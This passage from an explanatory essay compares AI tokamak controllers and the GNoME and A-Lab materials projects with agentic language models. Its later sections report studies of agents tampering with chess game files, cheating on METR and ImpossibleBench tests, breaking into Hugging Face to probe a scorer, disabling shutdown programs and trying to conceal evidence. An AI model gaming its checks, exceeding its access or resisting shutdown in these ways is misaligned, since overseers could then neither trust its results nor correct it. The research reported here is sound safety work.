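By 2025, the Luxembourg company Next Step Fusion, working with the University of California San Diego, had repeated DeepMind's kind of magnetic control on DIII-D, which is nearly twice the size of TCV. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that the controllers reached their targets in the first experiment without further tuning. In *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion*, the company's head, Aleksei Zolotarev, told NS Energy that the controller takes raw magnetic measurements and returns commands for the coils.

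Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) studied how to shut a plasma down safely. Their affiliations include Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts. According to their preprint, *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, they trained a model on 311 TCV experiments, only five of them in the high-performance conditions relevant to a reactor. They then used reinforcement learning to design shutdown schedules likely to avoid several kinds of instability. On TCV, these schedules produced statistically significant improvements in the current and energy left in the plasma when it ended. This program plans ahead, but only for the narrow task of lowering the current in a plasma.

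In 2026, researchers at Princeton introduced PACMAN, which connects several learned models in a loop that takes about 20 milliseconds. They tested it in five experiments on a working machine, with people setting the overall goals, according to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*. In one experiment, PACMAN detected signs of an instability about 200 milliseconds ahead and changed the plasma to prevent it, as Kowal (2026) reports in *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie*.

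*An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a way to train a network for this job without reinforcement learning. The method also shaped plasmas precisely on TCV, but it is not yet in routine use. Testing any new controller remains a problem because trial and error on a real tokamak is expensive and risky. Sina's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器* (December 2026) reported that researchers in Hong Kong and at Carnegie Mellon University had proposed RL4F, a benchmark for evaluating controllers without a real tokamak.

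### Robustness without resistance to shutdown

These controllers bear on Soares's argument that a plan robust enough to overcome obstacles will also tend to resist being switched off. They correct for noise, delays, extra heating and unannounced changes in the plasma. In one DIII-D experiment, a fault unrelated to the controller disturbed the plasma current, and the predicted likelihood of tearing jumped above the threshold. The controller immediately brought it back down, but the plasma later collapsed because it had lost too much current.

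But a controller learns to overcome only the obstacles that occur in its training. TCV's 92 magnetic measurements don't show whether an operator is about to end the experiment, and the controller couldn't stop her by changing the coil voltages.

The TCV controller's objective is less reassuring. The controller loses reward when a simulated run ends early, so it learns to keep runs going. In one test, Degrave and colleagues asked it only to maintain the plasma's position and current, and it also made the plasma rounder, which eliminated the vertical instability. Making the plasma rounder is a subgoal within the task, but it follows the same logic as an instrumental strategy because it removes a threat before the threat can interfere. As with AlphaZero, the controller is limited by what it can measure and do, not by its objective.

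The controller also doesn't search while it runs. The program computes the reward only in training, and the machine then runs on a fixed rule that turns measurements and targets into voltages. This rule is close to the book of regulations that Yudkowsky thought would be unmanageable in the open world. For 19 coils, training can produce a rule that fits in a processor's fast memory.

People wrote the simulator and the reward, set the safety limits, formed the plasma, and decided which shapes were worth studying. They already understood the physics well enough to put it into equations, so the reply about formalization applies here too. But the simulator was incomplete and in places wrong, unlike the rules of chess. Chelsea Finn's claim that a perfect simulation is needed was therefore too strong for this task, although the engineers had to know roughly where their simulator failed.

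Researchers want to give such systems more to do. Seo has suggested supplying data on other instabilities and letting the controller adjust more of the machine. Degrave and colleagues imagine designing new reactors by optimizing the plasma's shape, the sensors, the wall and the controller together. Under both proposals, engineers would still decide what data the system uses and what it can change.

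General models have taken over much of theorem proving, but speed is an obstacle to using them for plasma control. Tracey and colleagues suggest that a single large model might learn to control many kinds of plasma, but note that it would be hard to make it run fast enough. A general model could more easily work outside the fast control loop, where it might choose targets, rewrite rewards and schedule experiments while a small network sets the voltages.

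## GNoME and A-Lab: predicting new materials and making them

It is much harder to show that a powder is a new material than to check that a plasma has the requested shape. On 29 November 2023, DeepMind announced in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals. On the same day, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists soon argued that GNoME's list held little that was both new and useful, and that none of A-Lab's compounds was new.

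Both projects dealt with inorganic crystals, in which atoms repeat in a regular pattern. Batteries, solar panels and computer chips depend on them. A crystal's properties depend on the pattern as much as on the elements, since graphite and diamond are both pure carbon. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) quotes the materials scientist Basita Das, who estimates that a chemist produces one or two new materials in five years.

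### When a crystal counts as stable

In GNoME's calculations, a crystal is stable if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by forming other known compounds instead. Suppose the elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom, measured against the pure elements. Someone now proposes two more compounds:

| Proposed compound | Energy (eV per atom) | What the same atoms could form instead | Energy of the alternative |
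|---|---|---|---|
| A<sub>3</sub>B | −0.60 | Pure A and AB | −0.50 |
| A<sub>2</sub>B | −0.70 | Pure A and AB | −0.67 |
| A<sub>2</sub>B, once A<sub>3</sub>B is on the list | −0.70 | A<sub>3</sub>B and AB | −0.73 |

The four atoms of A<sub>3</sub>B could instead form two atoms of pure A, with an energy of 0, and one unit of AB, whose two atoms have −1.00 eV each. That mixture averages −0.50 eV per atom, which is 0.10 eV higher than A<sub>3</sub>B, so A<sub>3</sub>B is stable. A<sub>2</sub>B is unstable because its energy is higher than that of a mixture of A<sub>3</sub>B and AB, although it appears stable when compared only with the compounds already known.

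On a graph of energy against composition, stable compounds lie on a lower edge that chemists call the convex hull. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) gives GNoME's two best-known figures. It reports 2.2 million structures with lower energy than any combination of previously known compounds of the same overall composition. Of these, 381,000 remained stable when compared with each other as well. Earlier work had found about 48,000 stable crystals.

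### How GNoME searches

GNoME makes most of its candidates by taking a known crystal and swapping elements for similar ones. It can also replace only some of an element's atoms, which gives many more possibilities. These substitutions produced over a billion candidates. A second method starts from a chemical formula alone and, if the formula looks promising, tries 100 random arrangements of its atoms.

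A neural network then predicts each candidate's energy. Like AlphaChip's network, it works on a graph, here with a line between any two atoms less than 4 ångströms apart. The program checks the best candidates with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that is slower than the network. The results become training data for the network, and the stable crystals become starting points for new candidates.

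After six rounds, DFT confirmed more than 80% of the structures the network picked, up from less than 6% at the start. The network's average error fell from 21 to 11 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. Merchant and colleagues repeated the check with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% of the new crystals with two or three elements were still stable.

### A laboratory that picks its own recipes

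A stable crystal may still be hard to make, because the ingredients can form some other compound first and react no further. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe how A-Lab tries to overcome this problem. They began with the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted crystals, and looked for compounds that calculations rated as stable or nearly so but that had no experimental entry. They removed toxic, radioactive and very rare elements, along with anything likely to react with air, which left 146 compounds. From these, they chose the ones whose ingredients were easy to get.

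For each target, a model trained on recipes from 24,304 scientific papers suggested up to five sets of powders, mostly by analogy with similar compounds. Another model suggested a temperature. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and placed it in an X-ray machine.

A crystal deflects X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each structure produces its own pattern of peaks. One neural network predicted which crystals were in the powder. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, adjusted a model of the sample until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one as closely as possible. An attempt counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product. A-Lab's results depended on its makers' own analysis, whereas AlphaFold had been tested blind by outsiders.

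When a recipe failed, A-Lab worked out which compounds had formed along the way and looked for a route that avoided them. One target, CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub>, formed slowly because the intermediate compounds were almost as stable as the target, leaving only 8 meV per atom to drive the last step. A-Lab found a route through a different intermediate, which served as a subgoal within the task. This route left 77 meV per atom for the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

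The original paper reported 41 successes among 58 targets. Slow reactions accounted for most of the failures. Chemists normally deal with slow reactions by regrinding the product and heating it for longer or at a higher temperature, but A-Lab's program did not have that option. The researchers did this by hand and counted two more successes, for a total of 43.

### Crystals that exist only at absolute zero

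Two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri, reviewed GNoME's published predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some entries were easy to dismiss because they contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, as do more than 41,000 of the 384,870 crystals in the released database. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so actinium compounds are too scarce to build anything from.

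Their main objection concerns the order of the atoms. GNoME predicted a crystal of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen (TbSmSeO<sub>2</sub>) in which terbium and samarium occupy separate, regular positions. The two elements have the same charge in this compound and are almost the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random, making the material a variation on a familiar structure.

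DFT misses this because it calculates energies at absolute zero, whereas chemists make crystals in hot furnaces, where disorder lowers a crystal's free energy. In an ideal half-and-half mixture, it does so by kT ln 2 per mixed atom, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, or about 76 meV at 1,000 °C. Two of every five atoms in TbSmSeO<sub>2</sub> are terbium or samarium, so the ordered version would need an energy about 30 meV per atom lower to be as stable as the disordered one. Such a large difference is very unlikely for two elements so alike.

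Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random from the whole database. Ignoring the doubtful ordering, they found a known crystal with the same basic structure for all ten. The sample is small, but if a third of the entries had new basic structures, the chance of drawing ten familiar ones would be under 2%. Merchant and colleagues count more than 45,500 new types of structure. The ordering may explain much of this disagreement, since software that compares structures can treat an ordered version of an old crystal as a new type.

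The two chemists thought GNoME's overall compositions were credible and expected that some striking compounds were hidden in the list. They also proposed calling a compound a "material" only when it does something useful. By that standard, GNoME had proposed compounds but had not discovered any materials.

### What A-Lab had made

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed all 43 of A-Lab's claimed compounds and concluded that none was new. They found errors in 35 of the 36 that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes. In 24 cases, the X-ray data gave no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and chemists already knew a disordered version. In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly. Three compounds were already in the standard crystal database.

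Mg<sub>3</sub>NiO<sub>4</sub>, one of the two compounds that needed human help, is a clear example. The predicted crystal has magnesium and nickel in regular positions, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21°. The measured pattern has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms changes steadily from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. A random mixture with three parts magnesium to one part nickel should therefore have a spacing of about 4.203 ångströms, which is what A-Lab's sample had. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years. Five other products were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

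Leeman and colleagues blame the way A-Lab tested its results. A good fit to the expected pattern doesn't prove that the expected crystal is present, because different structures can produce nearly the same peaks. A chemist who claims a new compound also has to rule out known compounds that could have formed from the same ingredients. Closeness of fit was thus another proxy objective, and A-Lab's software could do well on it while misidentifying the powder.

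They didn't have the original data for their own analysis, so they reconstructed the X-ray patterns from published graphs, and they say others could improve on their fits. But the missing peaks and the known disordered compounds don't depend on fine details of the fitting.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, answered the first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He had no doubt that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

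In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and classed four as inconclusive, which makes the count 36 of 57. Reviewers checked this work. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, was also changed.

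Although the numbers are similar, the correction does not fully settle the dispute. Szymanski and colleagues count a synthesis as successful if it yields either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues would call many of those disordered versions known compounds, so the two groups can both be right about the same powder. In the corrected paper, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. The two groups still disagree about some of the fits, but the evidence that A-Lab made most of its targets is now much stronger than the evidence that any of them were new.

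### Prediction and synthesis since then

The best independent support for GNoME comes from chemists who weren't trying to test it. Merchant and colleagues built their candidates from databases as they stood in 2021, and later found that 736 of their predictions matched crystals other laboratories had made. This is good evidence that the method finds crystals that can exist, but we can't use it to estimate what share of the 381,000 could exist, because 736 is only 0.2% of them and chemists tend to make compounds close to those they already know.

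Progress in making predicted crystals has been slower. Dairaghi describes a 2024 project led by Joseph Montoya at the Toyota Research Institute, in which a program screened compounds of oxygen and two other elements for about $2.50 per compound identified. The team picked six to make and reported one new crystal, of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. In 2025, a group led from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore reported two more similar crystals. In both projects, the same people seem to have predicted and made the crystals, so the predictions were tested, but not independently. A 2026 review, *From prediction to realization*, still treats the gap between millions of predicted structures and several hundred real ones as the field's central problem.

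Newer programs produce candidate materials differently. *How to Efficiently Design 2D Materials for Electrochemical Applications Using Machine Learning* (2025) describes MatterGen, a Microsoft system that learns from known crystals to generate new ones directly. A-Lab's group has concentrated on the weak step, the analysis of X-ray results, with new software that refers ambiguous results to a human expert. The laboratory is still running, and Recatala Gomez's *A-Lab* (2026) presents it as a platform for battery materials.

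### Stable, new and useful

GNoME's designers could define stability as a difference in energy, so a program could search for stable crystals and a computer could check the results. Merchant and colleagues knew this definition was incomplete, and their paper lists disorder and whether anyone can make the crystals as open problems. The calculation tested a narrower claim than the one in the headlines, just as a correct Lean proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't prove the original.

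The search probably widened this gap. About 61% of the 381,000 stable crystals came from the step that replaces only some of an element's atoms. That step can find compounds that really are ordered, but it also produces ordered versions of crystals whose atoms would mix in a furnace. Many of those are stable according to DFT, and a more accurate DFT calculation at absolute zero wouldn't correct the mistake. This comes close to score exploitation, although nothing in GNoME was trained to look for flaws in DFT. DFT can also err in the other direction, as it does when it places LaMnO<sub>3</sub>, which chemists have made many times, 120 meV per atom above the hull.

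Newness can be partly formalized. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space* (2025) measures how far a crystal's geometry is from its nearest neighbour in a database, and its program found close matches for all 43 of A-Lab's compounds within seconds. GNoME could have used such a filter. Someone still has to decide how far from its nearest neighbour a crystal must be to count as new. Leeman and colleagues point out that specialists in different fields might disagree about whether silicon with a trace of another element is a different material from pure silicon.

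Usefulness is harder to define, even for a single purpose. Merchant and colleagues filtered their list for solids that might carry lithium ions in a battery and found 528. Cheetham and Seshadri replied that the proposed compounds contain elements that let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltages. People could add tests for voltage stability, cost, manufacturing and wear to the filter, but they would have to know beforehand which tests matter.

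GNoME searched over arrangements of atoms, and A-Lab chose powders and temperatures for a robot to use. Neither searched for plans in the open world. Critics of the claim about open-ended planning can say that GNoME's shortcomings were in chemistry rather than planning. Cheetham and Seshadri note that methods for calculating disorder already exist but take too much computation to run on this many candidates. Defenders can answer that the stated goal was materials to "power future technologies", and that someone has to choose a technology, find a way to manufacture the material and test it in a device. GNoME and A-Lab left those steps to people, so they are weak evidence about whether a narrow system could do them.

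## Agents that get a similar task and a wider choice of actions

In every case so far, the designers or a checker limited what the system could do. In the 2022 thread under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, credited such limits for the good behaviour of chess programs and said that "for now that box is robust". He said that a person without those limits would just get a copy of Stockfish, and that a person ordered to play better than AlphaZero would start acquiring resources.

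Mowshowitz also expects people to take the direct route when they have enough resources and can see a way to the solution. Detours should therefore appear mainly when a task is too hard to solve directly, which he thinks is true of most things worth doing. Three years later, a chess experiment came close to testing this.

### Chess with access to the computer

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, suspected that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems would pursue goals more relentlessly than earlier models. It had language-model agents play chess against Stockfish, an engine that none of them could beat fairly. According to Fortune (2025), the agents entered their moves through a shell, a text interface that can also run other programs and change files.

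Time reports that Palisade ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models in January and February 2025. The models wrote their reasoning on a scratchpad, which the researchers could read.

| Model | Attempts to tamper with the game |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 37% of runs, without hints |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% of runs, without hints |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | only after the researchers dropped hints |
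| QwQ-32B-Preview | none without hints |
| OpenAI o1 and o3-mini | none |

Only o1-preview succeeded in cheating. It did so in 6% of its runs, or about one in six of the runs in which it tried. While losing one game, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the record of the position to give itself a winning advantage, and Stockfish resigned. Fortune also reports that some agents used Stockfish to choose their moves, which is almost exactly what Mowshowitz had said a person would do.

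The task also met his condition for a detour, since the agents had practically no chance of winning honestly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the same agents would tamper with a game they could win without cheating.

The percentages are rough. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told Time that developers often change their models without telling users. In preliminary tests, o1-preview had tampered more often. The rate then fell, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, and Palisade left the earlier results out. Heavy demand had made R1's service unstable, so the researchers couldn't give it as much reasoning time. The behaviour didn't increase steadily with ability. The more powerful o1 never tampered, but when Palisade repeated the experiment with OpenAI's later o3, it found a larger effect.

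### What the instructions allowed

*A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* quotes Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, who objected to the word "cheating". He said it is "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and accuse it of cheating when it uses the moves available to it. López, who wrote the article, thinks the researchers probably didn't instruct the models properly. If they had told the models to follow the rules and the models had broken them anyway, López would call that an alignment problem.

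The prompt's wording supports this objection to some extent. It said the task was to win against a powerful chess engine, and it invited the agent to look around before starting. It didn't forbid changing files, and no security measure blocked such changes. Editing a saved game is often innocent, for example when a programmer wants to see how Stockfish handles a lost position.

On the other hand, all seven models received the same task, and five didn't tamper unless the researchers added hints. o3 still tampered when Palisade removed the invitation to look around from the prompt. This suggests that some models tamper more readily than others, but it doesn't explain why.

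Some agents looked for a way to win outside the rules of chess and found one. They didn't need any ill will to do so, and whether "cheating" is the right word matters little to the dispute about planning. The wider choice of actions made "win" ambiguous. The word has only one meaning for AlphaZero, because AlphaZero can win only through legal moves. When an agent can also change the file that stores the board, somebody has to say whether a win obtained that way counts.

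Palisade set out to find this behaviour and also campaigns on AI risk, so its choice of experiment was not neutral. It describes most research of this kind as "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave a certain way but reveal less about when and why it does. According to Fortune, the researchers warned against treating the result as a step towards machines taking over the world.

### Three scores for one model

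A shortcut in ordinary software work can be much harder to notice than a weak player's sudden victory over Stockfish. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, faced this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, a task's length is the time it would take a person, not how long the model can run. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some runs, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

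The estimate depends enormously on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work, and 11,400 hours is more than five years.

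To see why the treatment of cheating matters so much, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the tester leaves out the cheating runs. The model's time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

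No scoring rule solves the problem, because a run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving such runs out left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR detects cheating, since any cheating it missed would still count as success.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of what the model can do. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

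In the earlier cases, score exploitation mostly spoiled individual answers, but here it also spoiled the measurement of the system. GPT-5.6 Sol had enough freedom to act on the test itself as well as do the task. METR therefore had to decide afterward how to interpret each pass, whereas AlphaZero's wins over Stockfish need no such judgment.

An agent can even direct most of its effort at the checker. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked rather than at stealing the answers.

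### Wider actions or different training

AlphaZero and these agents differ in their training as well as in the actions available to them. AlphaZero learned only from games of chess, shogi or Go. Language models learn from a vast range of text, much of it about computers and people, and newer ones are then trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. Comparing AlphaZero with these agents therefore can't show which difference leads to tampering. Experiments that change either the training or the available actions, while keeping the other the same, give better evidence.

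*ImpossibleBench* (2025) varies the actions available to coding agents. The tests in its tasks contradict the instructions, so an agent that passes must have cheated. With full access, the agents can read and change the tests. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. Read-only access stopped agents from changing the tests, but not from writing code that gave the expected answers only for the tested cases. It worked especially well on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by changing the tests.

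So a narrower set of actions clearly helps, even with the same model, but it can also make the agent less useful. Hiding the tests lowered the agents' performance on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks, because honest programmers also learn from tests. Giving the agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance but left some ways to cheat.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) also studied the effect of training. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, which checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article.

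The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each an earlier model and a version with further training in reasoning. In every pair, the version with more reinforcement learning exploited the score more often, by between 32% and 170%. A rate of 20%, for example, would rise to between about 26% and 54%. The increase from DeepSeek V3 to R1 was 56%. On average, exploitation rose by 43% in settings without coding and by 301% in those with coding, perhaps because developers use so many coding tasks in this kind of training.

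This is good evidence that training matters, but it doesn't separate a preference for exploits from other explanations. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything, and one pair differed in another kind of training as well as in reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit a particular feature, or letting them give up on an impossible task, greatly reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

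Two of the eight settings are multiple-choice questions. In one, the model learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, and chooses it. A fixed action space therefore doesn't prevent score exploitation, as the loopholes in AlphaEvolve's evaluators had already shown, but it does limit what the exploitation can affect.

The same analysis applies to the chess experiment. If a filter had let through only legal moves, o1-preview could not have altered the game, however much its training inclined it to. Access to the computer was therefore necessary for the tampering but not sufficient, because most of the models had the same access and did not tamper with the game.

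Evidence on the role of training in real incidents is still incomplete. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether an agent's misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs and whether it appeared suddenly.

None of this shows that winning at chess requires an agent of this kind. In the 2022 thread, Ngo told Mowshowitz that a highly capable agent would probably do undesirable things on almost any task, so its behaviour on one task reveals very little about what that task requires. He asked instead how much initiative the first AI able to do the task would have. For chess, Deep Blue and AlphaZero had long since shown that little initiative was needed.

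### From exploiting a score to seeking power

An agent that exploits its score with a false chess position or a copy of Stockfish goes outside the task as its designers understood it, but it may not gain anything that helps with other goals, as it would from an instrumental strategy. The false position is worthless once the game is over, and the copy of Stockfish is useful only for chess. Understanding a scorer is more widely useful than either of these but less so than an instrumental strategy, because it helps with every task that the same scorer marks.

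Palisade came closer to testing for an instrumental strategy when it studied whether models would resist being turned off. It reports that some reasoning models disabled the program meant to shut them down, even when explicitly instructed not to. Here, too, the wording of the prompt had a large effect. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the resistance disappeared when a sentence in the prompt gave the shutdown instruction precedence over all others. Palisade then tried the same sentence on other models, and some of them still resisted.

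Ladish attributes the resistance to something like a drive to complete the task rather than a wish to survive. This doesn't rebut Soares's argument about off switches as obstacles, which doesn't depend on a wish to survive. The experiments show that some models treat shutdown as an obstacle in a small, artificial setting, where it would only stop them from finishing a task.

METR separates cheating from more serious tendencies such as "systematic powerseeking". It found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because developers who notice cheating would probably notice worse behaviour too. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, however, called that incident "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR's reassurance was also limited, because OpenAI had told it of cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself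 to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models show fewer such signs, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

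## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The agents that tampered with chess games could change files as well as move pieces. Each of the seven narrow systems was limited to a much smaller set of actions. The table shows what limited each system, how it searched, and what it was scored on.

| Case | What it searches | When | Who sets the actions | Checker | Does the score match the aim? | Was the score exploited? | Left to people |
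|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Lines of play | Training and use | Designers, from the rules | Rules of the game | Exactly | No known case | Choosing the game, encoding the board |
| AlphaFold | Network settings for predicting shapes | Mostly training | Designers: atom positions only | Experimental structures | Closely, for natural proteins | Yes, by design programs built on it | Solving the training structures, using the predictions |
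| AlphaProof | Proof steps | Training and use | Lean, which accepts or rejects each step | Lean | Exactly for the Lean statement, not always for the intended problem | No known case in finished proofs | Choosing problems, checking translations |
| AlphaChip | Positions of macros | Training, repeated on each new block | Designers: free cells on a grid | Formula for wires, congestion and density | Loosely, and hardly at all for timing | No bug, but some wasted optimization | Circuit, weights, wiring, choice of layout |
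| AlphaEvolve | Computer programs | Use | Users, plus the computer's settings | User's evaluator | Depends on the evaluator | Yes | Choosing problems, writing evaluators, approving results |
| Tokamak controllers | Rules that turn measurements into commands | Training | Designers: a few machine settings | Reward from a simulator or learned model | Well, where the model is accurate | None found | Models, rewards, targets, safety limits |
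| GNoME and A-Lab | Arrangements of atoms, recipes | Use, with retraining in GNoME | Designers: element swaps, powders, temperatures | Calculated energy, fit to X-ray data | Partly | Arguably | Judging newness and usefulness |

The systems differ most in when they search. AlphaEvolve does all its searching while in use, and the tokamak controllers do none while running, so a lack of search can't explain why all seven systems stayed within their tasks. In every case, designers, users or a checker determined the possible actions, and people chose the problem.

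The score matches the aim exactly only in board games, where people invented the rules that define winning. In the other cases, a mismatch does no harm until a search can reach the inputs where the score and the aim differ. For example, AlphaFold's errors on unnatural sequences can mislead a program that designs proteins but hardly affect a biologist who studies natural ones.

A checker that is adequate for one solver can be inadequate for another. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom had general models work on open Erdős problems through a command line. A model with that much freedom could, for example, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true. They therefore describe a second program that compares every definition with a trusted copy and rechecks the whole proof in isolation.

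### Hassabis's three criteria

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis said a problem is suitable for AI if it has a massive combinatorial search space, a clear objective to optimize, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. He put the number of positions in Go at 10<sup>170</sup> and the number of shapes a typical protein could take at about 10<sup>300</sup>. His general method is to learn a model from the data or the simulator, then use it to guide a search for solutions that score well on the objective.

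| Case | Huge space | Clear objective | Data or a good simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Yes, the rules simulate the game perfectly |
| AlphaFold | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 170,000 structures |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes, once the problem is in Lean | Yes, Lean runs every step |
| AlphaChip | Yes | Partly, because people must weigh several aims | Partly, because the fast estimate is rough and the accurate software slow |
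| AlphaEvolve | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator is sound | Yes, the computer runs each program |
| Tokamak controllers | Yes, though continuous rather than combinatorial | Yes, after designers combine several aims | Mostly, with known gaps |
| GNoME and A-Lab | Yes | Partly: energy is clear, usefulness is not | Partly, because the calculation ignores disorder and A-Lab's trials take hours |

Nearly every hard problem has a huge search space, so that condition rules out almost nothing. The family looking for a flat meets it, and they also have a clear objective, which is to sign a lease by the end of the month. But they have no simulator of how landlords will respond. A language model trained on millions of letters could predict some of the replies, so having a simulator is also a matter of degree.

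AlphaChip and the materials projects meet the criteria least well, and they are the two cases whose results other specialists dispute most. This suggests that a clear objective and a good simulator matter. But the evidence is weak, because anyone scoring the cases today already knows how they turned out, and Hassabis gave his lecture after every system in the table except AlphaEvolve had been announced.

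Hassabis also conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently model any pattern found in nature. If he is right, many more problems could have good simulators. People would still have to supply the objectives, which is where GNoME fell short.

### Simon on how problems get their structure

Hassabis's criteria describe the problem. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had argued half a century earlier that the solver matters as well. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he collected six conditions that people had proposed for a well structured problem:

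1. There is a definite test for a solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
3. It can represent the moves between them.
4. It can represent any knowledge it might acquire along the way.
5. If the problem involves acting on the world, the representation follows the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computation.

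Simon tried these conditions on theorem proving and chess, which seemed the safest examples of well structured problems, and found that neither fully met them. Someone proving a theorem may borrow an idea from a quite different proof, and nobody can list beforehand what might occur to her. In chess, the best move is well defined in principle, but a program can't calculate it, so it picks the move it estimates to be best and must re-evaluate when the opponent plays an unexpected move. Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between well structured and ill structured problems.

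Simon then looked at how people manage ill-structured problems, using the example of an architect designing a house. She has no definite test for a good house and no complete list of possible materials, which Simon notes could include ice or camel's hides. But she can divide the house into a floor plan and a structure, and the structure into parts such as a roof and utilities, until she is choosing a heating system that keeps the rooms at 70°F when it's −5°F outside. That small problem is well structured while she works on it, but she keeps getting new requirements from her memory, her handbooks and her client, and these change what she has to solve next.

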